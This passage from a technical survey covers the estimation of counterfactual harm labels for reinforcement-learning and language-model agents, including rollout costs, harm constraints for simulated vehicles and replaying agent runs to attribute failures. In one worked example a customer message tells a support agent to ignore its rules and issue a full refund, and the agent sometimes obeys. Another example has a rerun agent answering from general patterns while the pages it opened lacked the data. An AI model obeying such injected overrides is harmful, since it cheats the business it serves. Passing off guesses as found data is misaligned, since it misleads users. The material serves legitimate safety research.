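The amount of computation also depends on the baseline. With stepwise inaction, the program simulates two futures at each step, one after the agent's action and one after a no-op, which doubles the count to 200,000 model steps. With inaction from the start, one set of 20 rollouts covers the whole episode, because each rollout contains the baseline's state at every step. That takes 20 × 100 = 2,000 model steps if the program labels the run after it has ended and infers the hidden disturbance once.

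In a deterministic environment, one rollout is enough, because all 20 would be identical. Krakovna and colleagues reduced computation further in their 2018 grid worlds. The value of doing nothing from one state is a weighted sum of that state's own value and the value of doing nothing from the next state, so the program can store each result and reuse it in every rollout that passes through the same state.

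### How many rollouts a probability needs

Each rollout ends with the crate either whole or broken, and the share that end whole estimates the probability p that the crate would have survived. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an estimate from n independent rollouts misses p by ε or more:

P(|estimate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

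n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 this is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 rollouts. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many rollouts. Twenty rollouts guarantee only ε = 0.30, so they can't reliably distinguish a crate that would probably have survived from one with an even chance. With 738 rollouts at every step, the episode above takes 3.7 million model steps instead of 100,000.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any p, so it is conservative. If p is near 0.2, the normal approximation requires only about 246 rollouts. The 95% applies to each estimate separately, so on average up to five of the 100 estimates in an episode may be off by more than 0.05. Keeping all 100 within 0.05 with 95% probability takes 1,659 rollouts per step.

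Training can use far fewer rollouts. If the penalty is proportional to the probability that the robot caused the breakage, a single rollout is enough. The program subtracts the full penalty if the crate survives in that rollout and nothing if it breaks. Each penalty is noisy but correct on average, and the learning algorithm averages over many episodes. A single rollout isn't enough for a label with a threshold. If the label requires a survival probability of at least 0.9 and the true probability is 0.8, the label should always be false, but a single rollout would make it true 80% of the time.

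### Cheaper labels

The label caused_breakage is false whenever the crate is whole, so a program can skip the simulation in the 70% of runs in which nothing breaks. When a crate breaks at step 12, 738 rollouts from the start take 8,856 model steps, or about 2,700 per run averaged over all runs. Skipping the runs without breakage means the program can't identify the crates the robot saved, so it can measure harm but not benefit. Tracing the breakage to an earlier action, such as the nudge at step 9, requires rollouts from each of the twelve earlier steps and 6.5 times as many model steps. A crate that falls just after the episode ends gets no label, so the episode has to continue until the horizon of the comparison.

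Using the same random numbers in both courses makes the comparison less noisy. In the warehouse, the average effect of taking the aisle is 10 percentage points. With independent random numbers, the variance of the difference between one run with the robot and one without is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. If the same disturbances break the crate in both courses as often as possible, the two runs differ only 10% of the time and the variance is 0.09, so the same precision takes about a quarter of the runs. But sharing random numbers imposes a coupling between the two courses, and a programming mistake can easily make that coupling meaningless. If the robot's movement uses one more random number than standing still does, every later draw shifts by one place, and the forklift in the baseline gets a number that was used for something else in the other run. Giving each object its own sequence of random numbers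 prevents this.

When the agent trains in a simulator, the program can also reuse the random numbers of the actual run. It then doesn't have to infer the disturbance, and a single rollout replaces the 738 and gives the exact answer. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains why this matters for training. In its example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over both kinds of case can't produce both behaviours, so the paper suggests fixing the environment's random seed, though it says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

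*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that answer prompts together. It removes one agent's contribution, keeps the other agents fixed under the same sampling, and credits the removed agent with the difference in reward. This needs one counterfactual rollout per agent for each joint answer.

A label maker who only needs to know whether a probability is above a threshold can run rollouts one at a time and stop when the answer is clear, as Kazemi and Paoletti do. Suppose the threshold is a survival probability of 0.9. A standard sequential test compares two hypotheses on either side of it, say 0.95 and 0.85. With an error rate of 5% on each side, it stops when the results are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A broken crate is three times as likely under 0.85 as under 0.95, so the test stops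 if the first three crates break. A surviving crate is weaker evidence, so the test needs the first 27 to survive before it can stop with the opposite answer. The error rates aren't guaranteed when the true probability lies between 0.85 and 0.95, which is also where the test tends to run longest. The test also gives a poor estimate of the probability itself, because it stops when the results happen to be lopsided, so adding up these estimates would give an unreliable count of the damage.

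A rollout can stop early without losing accuracy once the simulated crate breaks, because the crate stays broken. It can also stop if the simulated warehouse reaches exactly the same state as the actual one under the same disturbance, because the two will evolve identically from then on.

Cutting rollouts short at a fixed length is riskier, because they can miss delayed effects. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) rolls out alternative behavior in a model to find unwritten safety limits. In one test, a simulated running robot had a limit on its horizontal position, which changes only gradually as its speed changes. None of the selected rollouts broke the limit at the first step, so simulating only one step would have made them all look safe, but the violation rate had reached 0.83 by the last step.

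A learned value estimate can replace the rest of a rollout that stops early. A neural network learns to predict, from any state, how badly things will go if the agent follows the baseline from there, and the program adds its prediction for the state where the rollout stops. The short simulation then accounts for the whole future, though the later part is only as accurate as the network. The prediction also averages over all possible disturbances, so the later part doesn't hold this run's disturbance fixed.

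### When the reward depends on history

Standard learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). A label breaks this assumption when its baseline starts at an earlier step. Suppose the robot finds a loose crate on Monday and pulls it to safety at step 5, just before the forklift would have shaken it down. On Tuesday the crate is secure from the start. At step 11 the warehouse is in the same state on both days, and at step 12 the robot drops the crate. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the label is false on Monday, because the crate would have broken anyway, and true on Tuesday. An algorithm that stores one value for each state and action can only learn the average of the two labels.

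One remedy is to include the baseline in the state. The program runs a second simulated warehouse in which the robot stands still, and gives the learning algorithm both states as a pair. The label depends only on the pair, so the Markov property holds again. Each copy of the baseline takes one extra model step per real step, or 100 per episode. But a warehouse with 1,000 states has up to a million pairs, so the learning algorithm has many more possible states to handle.

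Krakovna and colleagues use such a pair in their 2020 paper. Their agent earns an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks later. Alongside it, a reference agent follows the baseline from the start of the episode. A later task counts only if the reference agent could also complete it, so the agent earns no extra reward for preserving things that would have been lost anyway.

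In the sushi restaurant, one of the grid worlds tested, the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode without the baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated how hard each later task would be, the rate of interference was 0.64 per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The network version was less reliable than the exact method at preventing other side effects, but only it could handle the largest puzzle, with three boxes and three coins, because the exact method ran out of memory.

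These agents had no perfect simulator of inaction, unlike those in the 2018 experiments. The program predicted the effect of doing nothing from the agent's experience of doing nothing in each state. If the agent had never tried it there, the program assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those with an exact model. In a warehouse, assuming no change would produce unfair labels early in training. A robot that had never stood still while the forklift passed would get the blame for every crate the forklift broke, because the forklift breaks none in the robot's simulated baseline.

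Another remedy is to sample one state at random from the inaction rollout and use it as the baseline, whatever the current step is. If every episode starts in the same state, the average reward depends only on the current state. The comparison is less exact because the two states may come from different times. For example, if the robot breaks a crate at step 12 that the forklift would have broken at step 20, the label is true when the sampled state comes from before step 20 and false otherwise.

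The program could also compute a single penalty at the start of the episode by simulating the agent's behavior and the baseline for the same number of steps and comparing the final states. This requires a model that covers everything the agent might do, whereas the other methods only need to predict what happens when it does nothing.

Actor-critic algorithms make the larger state easier to handle. They train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict reward. Only the actor runs after training, so the maker can give the baseline state to the critic alone, and the robot doesn't need to run a simulator in the warehouse.

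### Do No Harm

The most direct test of counterfactual harm as a training signal is *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024), which trains simulated vehicles. It starts from a familiar method of safe training, in which the designer writes a function g that is positive when the vehicle breaks a safety rule, for example by crossing a wall. The algorithm maximises reward subject to g never being positive. To do this, it penalises violations with a weight that rises for as long as they continue.

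When some violations are unavoidable, the weight keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. For example, a vehicle that starts an episode at high speed just in front of a wall will crash whatever it does. The usual solution is to start every episode in a safe state, such as standing still, but then the vehicle rarely encounters the dangerous situations it most needs to learn to handle.

Vaskov and colleagues instead penalise only violations that the vehicle caused, compared with a default policy. For the rover, the default is to brake as hard as possible while steering towards the centre of the corridor. For the tractor-trailer, it is to brake as hard as possible and keep the wheels at their current angle. Let v be the worst value that g reaches later on, discounted for distance in time. The harm at a state is then roughly

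max{0, v_agent − max{0, v_default}}

Suppose g measures how many metres the rover has gone past the wall. If the rover goes 0.5 metres past it and braking would have stopped 2 metres short, the inner maximum turns −2 into 0 and the harm is 0.5. Without the inner maximum, the harm would be 2.5, and the rover would have to stay at least 2 metres short of the wall, as braking would, to avoid any harm. If braking would have taken the rover 1 metre past the wall, the harm is 0, since the rover did better than braking would have.

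At every state the vehicle visits, the program estimates v_default in four steps:

1. It copies the state and the random noise that affected the vehicle over the next N steps.
2. It simulates the default policy for N steps from that state, with the same noise.
3. At the last simulated state, a neural network predicts the worst violation that braking would still lead to.
4. The program works backwards to the starting state. At each step it takes the larger of g at that step and a discounted estimate of what follows. This estimate is a weighted average of the simulated result, with weight λ, and the network's own prediction, with weight 1 − λ.

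A higher λ gives more weight to the simulated steps, which share the actual run's noise, and less to the network's estimate, which averages over all noise. The program then estimates v_agent from the vehicle's actual behavior, computes the harm at each state, and uses the largest harm from that state onwards. The training constraint requires this maximum to be zero.

Restarting the baseline at every state keeps the Markov property, as stepwise inaction does. It also avoids the problem of the car that accelerates towards a red light, because it compares the baseline with what the agent actually does, not with a rollout in which the agent does nothing. A driver who accelerates and then stops in time has caused no harm, but one who drives through and hits a pedestrian has, because braking at some earlier state would have prevented the collision.

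### Results for the rover and the tractor-trailer

The rover had to drive around a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal. The floor's grip varied randomly between episodes, and the program added noise to the rover's observations and commands. Half of the rovers started in states where braking would not keep them safe. Vaskov and colleagues simulated 3,000 rovers in parallel over 15,000 updates, with N = 5 baseline steps of half a second each.

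The tractor-trailer had to park its trailer without hitting anything. Here g also grew with impact speed, so that harder collisions counted more. The trailers had random wheelbases that the agent could not observe, and 22% of episodes began in states from which braking would fail. This task used 10,000 vehicles in parallel and N = 4.

They trained ten versions of the agent, which differed only in the constraint and in how episodes started, and tested them from 20,000 random starting states. In the table, "harm" is the probability that the agent did harm compared with the default policy, and "success" is the probability of reaching the goal safely from a state in which braking would have been safe.

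| What training constrained | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Trailer: harm | Trailer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Size of harm | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Average difference from the default | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| The same difference, in probability of violation | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Probability of violation, safe starts only | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
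| Probability of violation, all starts | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Size of violation, safe starts only | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Size of violation, all starts | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Two earlier published methods, safe starts only | 0.06 and 0.09 | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.90 and 0.89 |

A harm constraint beat every other method on each vehicle, but it was a different harm constraint each time. On the rover, the best one had 0.02, against 0.04 to 0.10 for the constraints on violations. On the tractor-trailer, the best one had 0.11, against 0.16 for the best constraint on violations. Constraining the probability of harm worked best on the rover but was slightly worse than an ordinary constraint on the tractor-trailer.

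Vaskov and colleagues attribute this to how g depended on speed. To avoid all harm in an unavoidable crash, the tractor has to brake at exactly full force, and an algorithm that tries actions at random around a central value rarely does. Under a yes-or-no constraint, braking at 95% of full force scores the same as not braking at all, so the agent gets little indication of how to improve. An event label such as caused_breakage has the same weakness when used for training, so where damage comes in degrees, it makes sense to train on the amount of damage and keep the label for checking.

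The tables give one figure per method and don't show the spread between training runs, so we can't tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance. In 6% to 9% of tests, the tractor-trailer agents avoided a collision that the default, braking, would not have avoided. This suggests that a crude default does not stop an agent from learning something better.

The harm constraint added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer, including the time for the extra networks. The program simulated five extra steps for every step the rover took, so an increase of only 5% suggests that the simulator accounted for very little of the training time. Without the value network, the program would have simulated to the end of the 100-step episode, about 50 steps on average instead of five. Vaskov and colleagues warn that the rollouts could add significant computation when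 they are long and the simulator is slow.

The labels were also unusually accurate because the baseline was simulated in the same environment the vehicles trained in, and the program could read the noise directly, including the friction and wheelbases that the agents could observe only partly or not at all. The simulated steps therefore had no error, and any error in the labels came from the value network. A real warehouse offers neither advantage, so these results are best read as showing what harm constraints can achieve with perfect rollouts.

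### Replacing the rollouts with a learned predictor

The version in the third row of the table uses no baseline rollouts and relies only on the value network's prediction for the default policy. Compared with constraining the size of harm, it did equally well on the rover and somewhat worse on the tractor-trailer (0.14 against 0.11). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the rollouts, because this version also constrains the average effect instead of harm.

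Researchers who train teams of agents have long used such predictors to run fewer simulations. When a team earns a shared reward, a standard way to work out one agent's contribution is to subtract the reward the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action from the reward it did earn. This requires a separate counterfactual simulation for every agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, instead train a critic to predict the team's long-run reward and compute the comparison from its predictions. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and predicts the reward for each action the remaining agent could take. For five robots with ten actions each, it needs ten outputs rather than 100,000, one for each combination of actions. In battles in the video game StarCraft, their best agents were competitive with controllers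 that could see the whole map.

The critic compares an action with the average over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often the agent would choose them, rather than with a default action. This makes the comparison unsuitable for assigning blame. A robot that always knocks the crate down does no worse than its own average, so it would get no penalty. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) restores a default action and extends the method to continuous actions, such as steering angles, but it picks the default from the agent's experience. The meaning of a label based on that default would therefore change as the agent's experience changes during training.

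Such shortcuts do less damage when sharing credit than when penalising harm. In the team methods, the subtracted quantity doesn't depend on the action the agent chose, so on average it doesn't change the direction of learning, and errors in it only add noise. A harm penalty counts only the cases in which the baseline would have done better, so it changes what the agent learns, and a systematic error in the baseline biases the agent's behaviour.

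*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the rollouts with a formula. From recorded data, it estimates the average outcome r and the spread σ for each action in each state. If a is the agent's action and a′ the reference action, and the outcomes follow bell curves, the probability of harm is

Φ( (r(a′) − r(a)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(a′)² − 2ρ·σ(a)·σ(a′)) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes for the same person. The method subtracts this probability, times a weight, from every recorded outcome, and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted data. This is very cheap, but it compares only the immediate outcomes of the two actions, so it misses delayed harm altogether.

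The paper also proves a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. One term in the bound is the error in the harm estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the horizon, or the number of steps that matter. Doubling the horizon therefore quadruples this term for a given error.

The researchers applied the method to a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly records over five years. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. With ρ = 0 and a weight of 5, the new policy had an outcome of 5.11 (16% lower) and a harm rate of 0.08 (70% lower). Setting ρ to 0.5 or 1 gave fairly similar results.

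Recorded data can't reveal ρ, so the paper recommends trying a range of values. The choice can matter more than the HIV results suggest. Suppose the outcomes of two treatments have the same standard deviation, and one treatment is better by one standard deviation on average. The formula then gives a harm rate of 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. The HIV study reports the same harm rate at all three values of ρ for the policy that ignored harm, although the formula would normally give three different rates. The study therefore shows that the learned policy changes little with ρ, but it doesn't show how much the harm rate changes.

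## Re-running software agents from a saved state

When an agent works entirely in software, engineers can often run the baseline for real instead of predicting it. They can copy a database, let a program change it, then restore the copy and run the program again. Nobody can put a warehouse back exactly as it was at step 9, so a simulated forklift can only approximate the real one.

Suppose the warehouse's office uses a language-model agent to settle claims for broken crates by calling tools such as "look up order" and "issue refund". At step 4 the agent doesn't check the current refund policy, and at step 8 it pays a customer €400 when the policy allows €40. The label caused_overpayment is true if the office overpaid the customer and would not have done so under the baseline, such as one where the agent drafts the payment for approval.

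### The procedure

1. While the agent works, a logger stores the task, the settings and the starting state. It also stores every request to the language model and every tool call, with the answer and its place in the order of events.
2. The engineer picks a step, and a program restores the state just before it. The program can load a saved copy, or it can start from the beginning and repeat the recorded steps, giving the agent the stored answers instead of calling the model and the tools again.
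3. The program checks that the restored state matches the original one.
4. It changes one step, for example by replacing "pay €400" with "draft payment for approval".
5. The same agent, with the same settings, continues from there with live calls.
6. A fixed rule scores the end state, such as whether the customer has received more than the policy allows.
7. The program repeats steps 2 to 6 many times, and then equally often with the original step left in place.

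The check in step 3 can be strict. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stops a replay as soon as a request differs from the recorded one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) re-executes every recorded action and requires each tool's output to match the record byte for byte before changing anything.

### What the saved state has to contain

Re-running an agent from a saved state requires saving its files, its databases and the conversation it has seen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, add the state of the running process, which includes its position in any sequence of random numbers. They tested what happens without it on tasks in which tools fail at random, with a fixed rule in place of a language model. They took snapshots in 24 states and restored each into a process with the same random seed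 as the original run. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprint as the snapshot, and five copies of the same state always behaved identically to one another. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshot didn't record how many random numbers the program had already used, so every copy started again from the beginning of the sequence. Saving the position removed all the differences. Comparing copies with each other can't reveal this fault, because they all share it. The rule retried each tool until it worked, so the final result was the same in every state, and a label that depended only on the end state would still have been correct. A label for an event along the way, such as a failed payment attempt, might have been wrong.

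In another environment, copying a database's files back did not restore it, because the program kept using a version in memory and gave no warning.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard based on such checks. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore an executable state, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They should also publish a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. Claims about exactly what would have happened in one run require step-by-step agreement, while claims about average outcomes require only that restored and original runs have similar results, within a margin fixed in advance.

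The standard covers four kinds of change: correcting errors in the history, attributing the same words to a different speaker, replacing the history with neutral text of equal length, and inserting an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found earlier examples of all four but none with a measured certificate. They haven't applied the standard themselves or run the large experiment they outline.

Editing the agent's history without changing its environment can also create a situation that could never arise. If the agent has already paid €400 and the edited history shows a payment of €40, the agent continues with a false record of the customer's account. To measure the payment's full effect, the program has to restore the state from before step 8.

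Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four comparisons reproduced the original answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced it. Four comparisons are very few, but *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a reason to expect the problem. Rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, so answers can vary even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

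### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose an agent acted without reading the policy and failed its task. When an engineer restores the state before that action and lets the agent try again, it succeeds in 40% of reruns. When she replaces the action with "read the policy", it succeeds in 55%. The correction therefore raises the success rate by 15 percentage points.

If she runs only the corrected version, once, and it succeeds, she learns very little. Suppose she initially thought the correction was equally likely to work as described or to do nothing. One success raises her probability that it works from 50% to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.40), or 58%.

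Adding one plain rerun for comparison doesn't help much either. The corrected run succeeds and the plain one fails in 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of such pairs. The opposite happens in 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%, and in the remaining 49% both end the same way. With five reruns of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 5) ≈ 0.31

which is twice the size of the effect. She needs about 170 reruns of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

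Even then, as with the crate, she knows only the average effect. The probability that the correction would have made that particular failed run succeed is anywhere from 25% to 92%, depending on the coupling.

Luan and colleagues measured how unstable real agents are, using 536 failed runs from three systems in which several language-model agents work together on web tasks. All the runs had the model's randomness setting at zero. The same failure recurred 68% of the time when they restarted the task from the beginning, and 81% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and continued from there. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

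Restarting a failed task up to three times repaired 6.9% of the failures, but a success didn't always mean the agents had overcome the original problem. In one task, they had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the pages they opened didn't contain the data. In a rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer of 30% but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

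The best method in the study used a program that watched for suspicious steps, restored the state before one, and added an instruction based on the symptom. It repaired 20% of failures in a single attempt, compared with 4% for intervening at a random step and 1% at the last step. The study did not include reruns from the same suspicious steps without the added instruction, so some of the 20% may be recoveries that would have happened anyway.

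*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that is especially sensitive to chance successes. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three replacements, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. If the agent recovers 40% of the time whatever the replacement, the probability that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, so most harmless steps would count as responsible.

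The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but the researchers re-executed the later steps only for the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the arithmetic, web-search and medical questions, their method predicted the outcome instead, so the other 354 repairs have the weaknesses of any simulated baseline.

### Placebo reruns

Canale and Soulis compare each replacement action with a placebo, because a rerun agent may recover without one. Their agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. A program checks the final state exactly, including refunds to the cent. Another language model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. For the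 placebo, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

The study kept only failures that recurred reliably. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and recover in no more than 20% of plain reruns from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

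Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the correction because the chance of recovery depends on where the rerun starts. Plain reruns from just before the first irreversible action succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, while those from a randomly chosen step succeeded 28% of the time. In one task, the original run did not include a correct email to the customer, and nine models replaced the email. With each replacement, the agent succeeded in four or five of five runs, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, although it succeeded in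 three of five placebo runs from the same step. Without the placebo, this correction would have looked useless rather than harmful. Five runs are too few to be sure about a single task, but the errors partly average out over 62 tasks.

Canale and Soulis also wanted to avoid a weakness of benchmarks that score a diagnosis against human or automatic labels. They cite a finding that always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing suites. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), the source of this figure, report it in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* only for three sets of failures they built from simulated airline and shop customer service. On the hand-written part of Who&When, an established benchmark, the same approach is right only 12% of the time.

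The rule of always naming the last step works on their three sets because most failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up while it could still complete the task. No single step makes such a run fail, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check every stage of 596 failed runs and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them. On failures with such a step, the rule did little better than guessing.

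The shortcut of always replacing a run's last step also fails under ReplayRCA's scoring. When Canale and Soulis forced one model to do this, its score fell from 45 to 28 points.

### Resampling a step

An engineer can test whether a step mattered without proposing a correction. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, can restore the state before the step, let the same agent choose again many times, and compare the outcomes with the original failure. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's output, edit the conversation, or switch to another model from that step on. Each result is a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval.

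In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose it obeys the message half the time. If the program resamples the decision, half the reruns end without a refund. The same is true if it resamples the harmless lookup, because the agent then makes all its later choices again, including the decision. Resampling the refund or the confirmation doesn't change the outcome.

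Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision. The step this rule picks depends on the number of reruns. If the agent had a 5% chance of cancelling the refund in its final step, the rule would still pick the decision after a few reruns, but it would pick the final step after thousands.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure only together. For example, the office agent might misread the amount and then skip the check that would have caught the mistake. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It fixes the steps one at a time at what the agent actually did, and averages how much each step adds over every possible order. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and the reported total effect implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time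 when resampled.

The run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time when both steps are resampled, 30% of the time when one is fixed at its bad value, and always when both are. Fixing a step adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 to the failure probability if it comes first and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes second. Each step's share is the average, 0.455, so the two shares add up to 0.91, the full effect of both steps. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for a third step that didn't matter. Resampling one step at a time would instead give 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which counts some of the effect twice.

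These tests show that the calculation works when the answer is known. But Shah validated the method only on two synthetic models and used mock tools, so we don't know how well it finds the responsible step in long runs of real agents.

### Counterfactuals for the agent's own text

Rerunning the agent with fresh randomness gives an average outcome. To find out what the agent would have written under a different prompt with the same random numbers, a program can use Gumbel-max sampling to choose each token (a word or piece of a word). An operator who controls the sampling can save the random numbers when the agent first writes, instead of inferring them afterwards. The program then changes the prompt and generates the text again with the saved numbers. But one extra word early in the new text can shift the numbers used for every later word, as an extra draw did in the simulated warehouse.

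Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, make a more basic objection to token-level methods, which is that they make the token the agent chose more likely in the counterfactual even if it means something else there. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it, so a token-level method makes a cautious agent more likely to confront the lion.

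They add a variable for what the action means, such as whether it is cautious, and transfer this meaning between the two situations in three steps:

1. From the meaning of the observed action, the program infers the chance factors behind that meaning.
2. It uses these factors to calculate how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. It converts the meanings back into actions, choosing among actions with the same meaning in proportion to how likely the agent is to take them there.

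Suppose the agent would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If seeing it hide from the bear raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.8, option 1's probability becomes 0.8 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.48, option 3's becomes 0.32, and option 2's falls to 0.2.

This method needs only samples of the agent's answers, so it also works with models that other companies run. Pona and colleagues tested it on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, and found that it preserved the meaning of the original action better than a token-level method. But preserving meaning, which the method is designed to do, isn't the same as correctly predicting what the agent would have done. The result also depends on which meanings the user chooses to distinguish. If the user distinguishes only "pays" from "does not pay"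 for the office agent, payments of €40 and €400 are treated as the same.

### What nobody can restore

Restoring the database doesn't unsend an email the agent sent to a customer, and repeating the step for real would send another one. A replay therefore has to intercept calls to the outside world. Before the changed step, the replay program can return the recorded answers. After it, the agent may ask the customer something it never asked in the original run, and a model has to answer in the customer's place.

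Outside services can also change between the two runs. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's server answered normally during the original run but rejected a request during the replay because it had received too many. They say their replays are valid only if someone resets, isolates or restores the relevant outside systems. Shah excludes tools with real side effects.

The choice of stand-in for the customer can matter a great deal. Naagarajan and Streif tested a program that detects failed runs from the conversation text, with a language model playing the customer. It scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a different model did, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A label that depends on a simulated customer's replies could be just as sensitive to that choice.

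A stand-in works better when it takes the observed run into account. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile network according to an operator's written request. To predict what would have happened under a different request, they reuse the agent's saved random numbers, infer the network's hidden conditions from its measurements, and run a simulator under those conditions.

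They tested this on 100 cases, using a detailed emulator in place of the real network. The simulator's average error in predicted data speed was 0.15, against 0.28 for rerunning the emulator with fresh randomness. The simulator was simpler than the emulator, but it had lower error because it inferred the conditions of the particular run. But both used the same software and network layout, so the simulator was probably much closer to the emulator than a simulated customer is to a real one.

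### Finding the failing step and labelling harm

Most of this research is about finding the step that made a task fail. The same procedure can label harm, but it needs a different comparison.

An engineer looking for a failing step replaces it with a better action or a fresh choice, but one labeling harm replaces it with inaction or a safe default. Suppose the office agent always pays €400. Resampling step 8 produces another overpayment every time, so the step appears to have no effect. If the baseline is instead to draft the payment for approval, caused_overpayment is true every time, as long as the reviewer would have caught the mistake.

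The two searches can also point to different steps. Canale and Soulis accept a repair at step 4, where the agent should have read the policy, or at step 8, where it should have paid the right amount. Skipping the policy didn't cost the office any money by itself, since an agent that did nothing afterwards would never have paid. The label therefore belongs to step 8. When an agent gives up without doing any damage, one of its steps may still count as failing by convention, but the label is false if the baseline is inaction. Only a duty baseline would count the failure as harm.

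What the agent does after the changed step also matters. A repair has to let the agent continue, because it tests whether the agent then completes the task. An inaction baseline has to keep the agent idle after the change. If the program removed the payment at step 8 but let the agent continue, the agent might pay €400 at step 9. The overpayment would then happen in both runs, and the label would be false only because the agent made the payment one step later.

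No language model runs in the baseline, so the label takes less compute and the agent's own randomness no longer matters. If nothing else in the office affects the customer's refund, one rerun is enough to determine the label. But if a clerk was also working through the claims that afternoon, the replay has to include her, since she might have made the same €400 payment herself.

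## Measuring how simulator errors change the labels

Suppose the warehouse robot takes the short aisle in 1,000 runs and 300 crates break, but the forklift would have broken 200 of them anyway. This assumes the coupling with the greatest overlap, in which the robot and the forklift both bring down the loosest crates. For each broken crate, the simulator predicts whether it would have survived if the robot had stood still, and 10% of these predictions are wrong.

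| | Simulator predicts breakage | Simulator predicts survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot caused the breakage | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Crate would have broken anyway | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The label caused_breakage is true for the 110 crates that the simulator predicts would survive. It is correct for 90 of them, or 82%. The other 20 are false blames, and the 10 crates in the top left cell are missed harms.

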